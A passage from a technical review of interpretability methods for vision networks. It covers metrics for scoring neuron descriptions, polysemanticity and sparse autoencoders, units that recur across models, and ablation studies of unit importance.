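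| Score | Units whose score fell: half the labels removed | Units whose score fell: labels doubled | Ranking on known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, reversed | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC, usual version | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
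| Purity | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, mostly top images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Of the 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 clearly passed. F1 combines purity and coverage into one number. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots purity against coverage as the threshold on the concept ratings changes. The mean activation difference is the unit's average response to images with the concept minus its average response to the rest.

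The correlation is Pearson's:

r = (1/n) Σ (a(x) − ā) · (c(x) − c̄) / (σ(a) · σ(c))

Here a(x) is the activation for image x, c(x) is the concept's entry for that image, ā and c̄ are the averages over all n images, and σ is the standard deviation. For the pets unit, the score is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because that concept has the same entry for every image.

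Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pictures show lamps, and a unit outputs 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest. If half the lamp labels are deleted, 50 pictures are still labelled as lamps, and the other 50 are wrongly counted among the 99,950 without lamps. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. But AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the unit still responds more strongly to each labelled picture than to nearly every unlabelled one.

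The class selectivity index has the same weakness, although it isn't one of the 18 scores. Take the earlier example of a unit with a mean response of 10 to its favoured class and 0.5 to 999 other classes of equal size, which has an index of 0.905. If half of the favoured class loses its label, the mean for the labelled half stays at about 10, while the mean for everything else rises to

(999 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10) / 999.5 = 0.505

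and the index becomes 0.904. The change of 0.0009 would not even count as a fall in the test. Doubling the labels at random does lower the index, to 0.83. It can therefore expose a description that is too broad, but hardly one that is too narrow. A unit that responded equally to Monarch butterflies and maypoles, and to nothing else, would have an index of 0.998 for each.

People are more likely to confuse "dog" with "animal" than with a mix of dogs and random unrelated pictures, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer with real narrower and broader categories, such as a subclass in place of a random half. The scores that had passed the earlier tests still fell for more than 90% of units, and purity still never fell for broader categories.

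The tests also cover descriptions that are partly right. A description that names only one of a unit's two functions is too narrow, and the description "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network that recognises birds, its ranking result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other scores stayed the same. Correlation is the safer choice because such a constant is meaningless: the next layer can cancel it out. The ranking results are based mostly on output units, and hidden units may behave differently. Coverage fails a test but still ranks known units nearly as well as IoU does, so the tests and the rankings don't agree completely.

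### The cost of sampling mostly top images

Rating every image is expensive, so some researchers calculate the correlation from a small sample of strongly activating images and a few random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, the ranking result fell from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below the result for purity.

Rarity is again the reason. If a concept occurs in one image in 1,000, doubling its labels adds about one false label per 1,000 images. A random sample of 25 images has only a 2.5% chance of including a falsely labeled one, so the score nearly always stays the same. In the simulation with a concept this rare, the score fell in 2.7% of cases. Half the sample tests purity, and the other half is too small to test anything else.

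### CoSy and the gap in LINE's results

A description such as "table-based exercise" has no labelled dataset, so *CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to make pictures of what it names. The benchmark then compares the unit's responses to these pictures with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs, using two scores. One is AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the responses to the control photographs.

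CoSy's design guarantees some missing labels. If the description is "dog", some control photographs show dogs but still count as pictures without the concept. CoSy therefore needs scores that missing labels barely affect, but such scores also fail to penalize descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, generated pictures of Dalmatians would score about as well as generated pictures of every breed. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage with generated pictures, measuring purity by having people judge the images that most activate the unit, and combining the two into an F1 score.

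Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE, which searches for a label by generating pictures of candidate concepts, with both of CoSy's scores. Because neither passes both label tests, they also calculated a correlation. SigLIP rated how well each photograph in a validation set matched the label, and they correlated the ratings with the unit's real activations. This is correlation scoring, which Oikarinen and Weng had used for their weighted sums of concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues print the correlations in tenths, so their 0.47 stands for 0.047. The averages over six networks, with 100 units from each, are:

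| Method | AUC | Mean difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, three best concepts joined | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of a unit's preferred images and has a language model summarise the captions. It has the lowest AUC but a higher correlation than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, though a software bug affected its results on two of the six networks. LINE's search raises the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and leaves the correlation almost unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found only a weak relation between the two scores across individual units.

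LINE's AUC also depends partly on the image generator. LINE and CoSy normally use the same one, and LINE's AUC fell to 0.93 with a different one. That is still well above the other methods' scores, so the shared generator explains little of LINE's lead.

An AUC of 0.95 looks excellent, but a label with a correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's responses, which looks like failure. At least four things could contribute to the gap between the two scores.

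Rare concepts produce such a gap even when the labels are perfect. Suppose a unit's responses to pictures without the concept follow a bell curve, and its responses to pictures with the concept follow the same curve moved up by 2.33 standard deviations. The AUC is then 0.95 however common the concept is, but the correlation is 0.57 if one picture in ten shows the concept and 0.07 if one in 1,000 does. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, though. With LINE's mean difference of 3.71 standard deviations, a concept that appears in one photograph in 1,000 would give a correlation of about 0.12, more than twice the reported average. Generated pictures may also activate a unit more than real photographs of the same thing.

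Noise in the concept ratings lowers the correlation further. If raters were wrong about 13% of pictures and a concept occurred in 50 out of 50,000, they would correctly mark about 44 of the 50, but also mark about 6,500 pictures that don't show it. A unit that detected the concept perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.07 with their ratings. SigLIP makes different mistakes from people, but for a rare concept, a small share of false alarms also lowers the correlation this way.

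A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. If it responds equally to ten equally rare concepts and to nothing else, the label for one of them has an AUC above 0.99 and a correlation of about 0.31. Joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, which is consistent with units that respond to several unrelated things, but also with units that have a single function broader than any one label.

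Finally, the way LINE calculates its correlations may be part of the problem. For CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, LINE's table implies a correlation of 0.033. Oikarinen and Weng report 0.187 for the same method, network and layer, also using SigLIP. With a sample of 100 units, chance can't explain a difference this large. It may come from the ratings, which Zaigrajew and colleagues describe as similarities between image and label, while Oikarinen and Weng use estimated probabilities. LINE's correlations are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much of a unit's behaviour a label captures.

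*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies correlation scoring to parts of an image. A simulator predicts the neuron's activation for each visual token (the model's representation of one part of the image), and the score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations. Like IoU, and unlike scores for whole images, this score takes location into account.

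### Asking people about ordinary images

People can also rate images for correlation scoring, but having three people rate all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for a single description would cost about $600. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced this to $0.72 by having two people rate each of 90 images.

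Most of the saving comes from importance sampling. SigLIP first roughly estimates which images contain the concept. The method then favours images for which both the activation and the estimate are far from average, because these affect the correlation most. Each rating is weighted in inverse proportion to the image's chance of selection, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. The mixture of top and random images lacks this correction. For the same accuracy, importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many images as uniform random sampling.

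The rest comes from handling mistakes better. In a trial with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept has a prior probability of 1% in an image and two such raters both report it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. Using SigLIP's guess as the prior for each image, instead of 1% for all, cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

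With these methods, the researchers compared five kinds of description on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer:

| Method | ResNet-50, prior of 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, prior of 1% | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
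| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The linear explanations, here limited to a single concept, scored highest throughout. They are the only descriptions in the test that Oikarinen and Weng's method chose to fit the whole range of a unit's responses. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect can write much more detailed descriptions, but the researchers think these are too specific because both methods focus on the strongest responses. The quality of these descriptions also varied more from unit to unit.

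The winning method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. With the 1% prior, its lead over the next best method is only about one and a half standard errors on each network. SigLIP still helped select the images, though the weighting should correct for that. The ranking is therefore plausible, but less certain than it looks with the SigLIP prior.

Even at the best average, 0.24, a one-concept description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a unit's responses. Some of the unexplained variation comes from rating error. Longer descriptions score higher, at least when SigLIP supplies the ratings. For the ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng reached 0.38 with weighted sums of several concepts.

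### Whether another dataset would give the same label

All these scores come from a particular set of images, and a different set might have produced a different winner. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured score can be from the value one would get with unlimited images. For AUC, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

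√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.02 for a concept in one image out of ten and 0.19 for a concept in one out of 1,000. If one picks the best of 1,000 candidate labels, δ has to be divided by 1,000, and the second limit grows to 0.33. These are worst-case guarantees and typical errors are smaller, but an AUC for a rare concept needs far more images than one for a common concept.

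In their simulation of a concept this rare, AUC and coverage were the least reliable scores because both depend on the few images that contain the concept. (This paper calls coverage "recall", the opposite of what "recall" means in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.) Purity and IoU did better. Plain accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, stabilized fastest, but it fails both label tests because, for a rare concept, it mostly counts images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

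Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check, the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, and label the unit again. After 100 rounds, they add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the rounds. If the label is "lamp" in 70 rounds, "chandelier" in 26 and "ceiling" in 4, the set is "lamp, chandelier". They can guarantee a minimum probability that the set includes the right concept, but only if that concept is on the candidate list and its true score is higher than all others by a known margin.

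Yan and colleagues compared the labels that Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect gave to units of a ResNet-50. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included "fostering" and "bibliographic". The researchers suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses information about where in the image a unit responds.

A stable label can still be wrong. Resampling cannot correct a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If every lamp in the dataset stands on a table, every lamp in a new sample will too. In the automated comparison that preceded the crowdsourced study, Network Dissection's labels for a ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.12, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's. The researchers attributed the lower score to Network Dissection's concept list, which lacks the animal species that many late units in an ImageNet network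 respond to. When the right word is missing from the list, the method may return the same wrong word every time.

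## Units that respond to one feature and units that respond to several

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a unit in CLIP that responds most strongly to images ranging from cellphones to rulers.

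One label cannot describe a unit that responds to several features. Suppose a unit's responses are about 10 for car fronts and 7 for cat faces, and the probing dataset has 1,000 pictures of each. The label "car" has a purity of 1 for the unit's top 100 pictures, but an IoU of only 0.5 over the whole range. As with LINE's low correlations, the low IoU could also mean that the unit has one function broader than the label.

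Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much the pictures that activate a unit have in common, without naming a concept.

### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which features outnumber units. Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the network needs three features. Cat faces activate A, houses activate B, and car fronts activate both. Unit A then responds to cat faces and car fronts, like the unit in InceptionV1. The next layer can still separate the three features, using only weighted sums and ReLUs:

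| Picture contains | A | B | Cat: max(0, A − B) | House: max(0, B − A) | Car: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and house | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is wrong, because the network mistakes a cat in front of a house for a car. How much this matters depends on how often cats and houses appear together. If cat faces and houses each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other, only one picture in 10,000 contains both. If each appeared in half of all pictures, a quarter would contain both. Sharing units therefore works well only when the features are rare.

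A network can also have polysemantic units without superposition. Randomly rotating the AlexNet layer mixed its original units together, but the layer represented nothing new. Telling the two cases apart would require counting a network's features, but the features of a real network are not directly available, as Dravid, Bahri and colleagues point out in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. In practice, researchers judge units by the pictures that activate them.

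### Predicting a unit's response

If the images that activate a unit have something in common, a person who has seen some of them should be able to recognise others. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

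The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs. With synthetic images from activation maximisation, they were right in 82% of trials and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. The synthetic images therefore help people predict a unit's response to new photographs, but the unit's preferred photographs help more.

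A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. The number of reference images had a larger effect, with accuracy rising from 73% for a single strongly activating photograph to 91% for the full set of eighteen.

To get an upper limit on how much the images help, Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. They also admit they were often surprised that participants found the right answer, and could not explain how participants did it.

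Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test on 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people for each unit. The networks ranged from 7 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and slightly lower on the most recent designs.

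The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's responses. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where the photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder ones. People who recognise what activates a unit most strongly may therefore know little about how it responds to other images.

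Some of this drop could come from polysemantic units. For the imaginary unit that prefers cars to cats, the reference images would all show cars, but a photograph that produces a weaker response might show a cat. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a version of this problem and found that the units' responses form a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top. This makes two cleanly separated functions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out two functions with overlapping responses, which can also add up to one smooth curve.

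The test can also miss a polysemantic unit. If five of the nine reference images show cats and four show cars, a participant can easily match a new cat or a new car. A high score therefore shows that the unit's strongest responses are predictable, but not that they have one cause.

### An automated prediction test

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of reference images E. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

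p = σ( ( [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] ) / α )

where a plus marks strongly activating images, a minus marks weakly activating ones, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The constant α is 0.16. (The paper prints it as a multiplier, but no score could then exceed 0.66, and many of the reported scores are above 0.9.) Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35, which gives a probability of 0.90. A unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

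For units that people had already rated, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the estimated limit of 0.82 set by the small number of raters per unit. The researchers also used the score to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest new units in each of two networks before anyone had seen them. People then did much better than usual on the easy units and much worse on the hard ones. This is good evidence that the score can replace people on this task, though it has the same limits as the task.

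Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated test to compare more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected under superposition, because fewer features have to share a unit when a layer has more units. But the researchers warn that other properties, such as a layer's depth, may explain part of this trend.

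They also followed one network through its training. It scored above chance before training began, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images and then declined. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a unit with a lower score may have one function that is hard to see rather than several.

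### Sparse autoencoders

If features share units because there are too few units, one remedy is to translate the layer into a larger set. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps, both learned from examples. Its encoder turns the layer's list of activations v into a new list φ, usually a longer one, and its decoder tries to rebuild v from φ. In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ · Σ φ(k)

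where v̂ is the rebuilt list and φ(k) is the activation of new unit k, which is never negative. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each picture with few active units. Other versions simply limit the number of active units to K.

For the layer with units A and B, the sums in the table's last three columns could serve as three new units, one for each feature. The decoder would rebuild A as cat + car and B as house + car. However, the autoencoder would rebuild the picture with a cat and a house perfectly by activating the car unit alone. The penalty would be lower for this wrong answer than for the right one, which needs two active units. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not prove that the new units match the network's own features.

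### The MonoSemanticity score

To test whether these new units are more coherent, Pach and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS). It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

MS = Σ ã(n) · ã(m) · s(n, m) / Σ ã(n) · ã(m)

The sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The similarity s(n, m) is the cosine similarity of their embeddings from an image model, usually DINOv2. The activation ã is the unit's response, rescaled so that its lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1.

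Suppose that all but three images leave a unit at its lowest response. Only the pairs among those three then count. They show two phones, with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, and a ruler. For one unit the ruler's activation is 0.1, and for another it is 1:

| Pair | Similarity | Weight if the ruler is at 0.1 | Weight if the ruler is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 and phone 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
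| Phone 1 and ruler | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Phone 2 and ruler | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| MS | | 0.666/0.98 = 0.68 | 0.90/2.6 = 0.35 |

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give the second unit the higher score (0.90 against 0.666). Only the version given here fits the paper's text, which describes a weighted average and reports scores of up to 1.00 for units that are active on few images.

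To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. In 1,000 such comparisons, people agreed with the score 56% of the time when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90% of the time when they differed by over 0.5.

Pach and colleagues then compared the ordinary units of a CLIP vision transformer with units from sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. These are their results for the last layer, using a type called Matryoshka, which must also rebuild the layer from smaller groups of its units:

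| Units | Best MS (DINOv2) | Mean MS (DINOv2) | Mean MS (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Sparse, same number | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Sparse, 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Sparse, 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The sparse units score higher in every column. The researchers emphasise that this holds even when there are no more sparse units than ordinary ones, so requiring sparsity helps by itself. But comparing the best units, 0.01 for ordinary and up to 1.00 for sparse, makes the difference look larger than it typically is. The mean for the sparse units is only about 0.2 when DINOv2 measures the similarities. When a CLIP model measures them instead, the means are 0.48 for ordinary units and about 0.6 for sparse ones.

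The ordinary units' scores are also suspiciously uniform. With DINOv2, their mean is 0.0135 and their standard deviation is only about 0.0002. The formula suggests this is because ordinary units in these layers can take negative values, so an average picture is probably somewhere in the middle of the rescaled range instead of at 0. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 for 100 parrots and 0.5 for 9,900 other pictures, pairs of parrots carry only 0.04% of the weight. If two parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs average 0.0135, the unit's MS is 0.0138. If the other pictures were at 0, its MS would be 0.9, even though its top 100 pictures would be the same.

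MS thus measures both how weakly a unit responds to most pictures and how similar its preferred images are. This is defensible, since a unit that is half active for everything is not very selective. But for an ordinary unit, a score of 0.01 is almost no evidence of whether the images it responds to most strongly have a common theme.

It may also explain a disagreement with the automated prediction test. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues compared a network's original layer with two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. Their test uses only the two ends of a unit's range, so activity in the middle doesn't lower the unit's score. The networks and autoencoders also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

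The most coherent set of units was a poor description of the layer as a whole. With only one active unit per picture, the mean MS was 0.37, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31% of the variation in the layer's activations. With 50 active units, it reproduced 75%, but the mean MS fell to 0.07.

### What image similarity misses

An embedding mostly summarises what a whole picture shows. A curve detector responds to clock rims, wheels and cups, and pictures of these look quite different, so it would probably get a low MS even though it detects one feature. The opposite error is also possible because MS, like AUC, ignores where in the image the unit responds. A unit whose preferred images all show koalas in eucalyptus trees would get a high score whether it responds to the koalas or the leaves.

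A single average similarity also can't distinguish a unit with two functions from a unit with one broad function. Suppose half of a unit's preferred images show cats and half show cars, with similarities of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The average is about 0.45. A unit that responds to animals in general would get the same score if every pair of its preferred images had a similarity of about 0.45.

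Dreyer and colleagues, whose SemanticLens method also represents units by embeddings, therefore measure clarity and polysemanticity separately. Clarity is how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's example images, and polysemanticity is whether the images contain several distinct themes. They compared both measures with people's judgements in user studies. The unit that responds to cats and cars should have low clarity and high polysemanticity, while the animal unit should be fairly low on both.

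### Units that recur across networks

Dravid and colleagues look for units that recur across separately trained models, which they call "Rosetta Neurons". A unit that represents a real feature of the visual world may have a counterpart in other networks trained on similar pictures, while a unit that mixes several features is probably found in only one network.

To find matching units, the researchers generated 50,000 pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and ran them through a second network such as CLIP or DINOv2. They aligned the activation maps of both networks to one grid and calculated the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, over all positions in all pictures. Two units match if each is the other's most strongly correlated unit in the opposite network. If u's best match is v, but v correlates better with w, another unit in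 u's network, then u and v don't match.

The researchers repeated this for pairs of increasingly large models, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of recurring units grew as

R = c · xᵅ

where x is the average number of units in the two models, c is a constant, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Language models gave similar exponents.

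A larger model also offers more candidates, so some matches will arise by chance, but chance explains very little of the trend. Untrained networks, used as a control, produced few matches and no consistent growth with size. In a family of language models given the same amount of training at every size, two training runs shared 517 of 3,072 units in the smallest model (17%) and 5,178 of 98,304 in the largest (5%). Before training, the largest had 106 matches. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

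Their explanation starts from superposition. They rank the features r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assume that a feature's importance falls as r to the power −β. The quantity s(r) measures how cleanly a single unit isolates feature r, as the ratio of that feature's signal to everything else in the unit. A model with N units then maximises

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s(r)), with Σ s(r) ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a blurred feature is worth more than further purifying a clean one. The solution is s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cut-off rank r₀, and 0 for the rest, which stay spread over many units.

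For β = 2, the total amount of isolation is about (r₀ − 1)², so a cut-off of 10 needs a total of 81 and a cut-off of 20 needs 361. A model therefore needs about four and a half times as many units to double the number of features it isolates, and the top feature's isolation rises from 99 to 399. The model predicts that recurring units become more numerous, rarer as a share of the total, and more selective, while the other units increasingly respond to less important features. For large N, the exponent is 1/β, so the observed values would require β to be between about 1.4 and 2. The researchers assume this pattern of importance and do not measure it in real networks.

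To test the prediction about selectivity, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether each unit responded to one feature, based on its top 20 images and their activation maps. The instructions counted textures and abstract concepts as features, as well as objects, so a curve detector could qualify. At each size, they tested five groups of 100 recurring units and five groups of other units. In CLIP models, the share of units judged to respond to one feature rose with size among the recurring units and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern.

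GPT-5.4's judgements have some predictive value. After seeing a unit's top 20 images, it had to separate the next five from five in the lower half of the unit's range. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But this only tests whether it can recognise more of the strongest responses, not the weaker ones. The share of units that passed also fell as the researchers showed more images, although the gap between recurring and other units stayed about the same.

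Whether a unit responds to one feature or several also depends on how broadly one defines a feature. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. It responds to one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature, but to two if only species count. They therefore treat the results as trends across whole populations of units, not as classifications of individual units.

A second measure, excess kurtosis, uses the whole dataset instead of only the top images. The researchers calculated it from each unit's pre-activations. It is high when most responses are close to average and a few are extreme. In CLIP, it rose with size for recurring units and stayed flat or fell slightly for the others. This supports the claim that recurring units become more selective, but not that each responds to one thing, because a unit with rare, strong responses to both cats and cars would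 also have high kurtosis.

These findings are compatible with the human experiments, in which larger networks were no easier to understand. Those experiments sampled units at random, and recurring units are a minority that shrinks as networks grow. For example, their share might fall from 10% to 5%, while the proportion with one clear feature rises from 60% to 80% among recurring units and falls from 40% to 35% among the rest. The overall proportion would then drop from 42% to 37%, despite the rise among recurring units.

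The growth law does not hold for every network. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the number of recurring units did not increase steadily with network size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the network distributes features among its units.

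## Whether selective units matter to the network

Suppose a unit in a scene network responds strongly to beds and to little else. It is natural to infer that the network needs this unit to recognise bedrooms. Written out in full, the argument is:

- The unit is selective for beds.
- Later layers use the unit's response to compute the score for "bedroom", and no other units supply the same information.
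- So the network would recognise fewer bedrooms without the unit.

The claim that a unit matters because it responds to beds assumes that the network needs the unit to recognize beds. People usually leave this assumption unstated, and no measure of selectivity can establish it. It is false if the weights leading out of the unit are close to zero, or if another unit also responds to beds.

A lack of selectivity doesn't show that a unit is unimportant, either. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe a case with two units that are either on or off, where a picture shows a dog if exactly one is on and a cat if both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half the dogs and half the cats, so neither is selective. Yet together they determine the answer, and if either were removed, the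 network could only guess.

### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested the inference on three networks: a fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index, which is based on its mean responses to its favoured class and to the other classes.

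In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Removing highly selective channels from the ImageNet network did no more damage than removing unselective ones. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers and that the later layers showed no relation. Mutual information between units and classes gave similar results.

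They concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that research based on such units may be misleading. But they noted that they had not measured selectivity for features such as curves or textures, so the result might not extend to those.

Setting a very selective unit to zero should do little overall damage. If the unit is active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing it changes nothing for the other 999. Even if the network then misclassified every picture in that class, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

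Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy in each class. Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom". With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

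Many other units in the bed unit's layer also matter to particular classes. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. No single unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

With 365 classes and 200 test photographs per class, the worst class's result may be due to chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's units at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed one of the resulting directions at a time. Removing a direction harmed the worst-hit class less than removing an actual unit did.

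They also confirmed that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But it does more damage to the worst-hit class. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks could use class selectivity alone to predict the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in two other networks. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but wrong for most units. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the worst-hit class is not always the one the unit responds to most strongly.

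### Removing many units at once

If two units do the same job, removing either one alone does no damage. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed units cumulatively, starting with the highest or lowest scores. They used fully connected networks for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs. One of their scores measures how much a class changes the chance that a unit is active:

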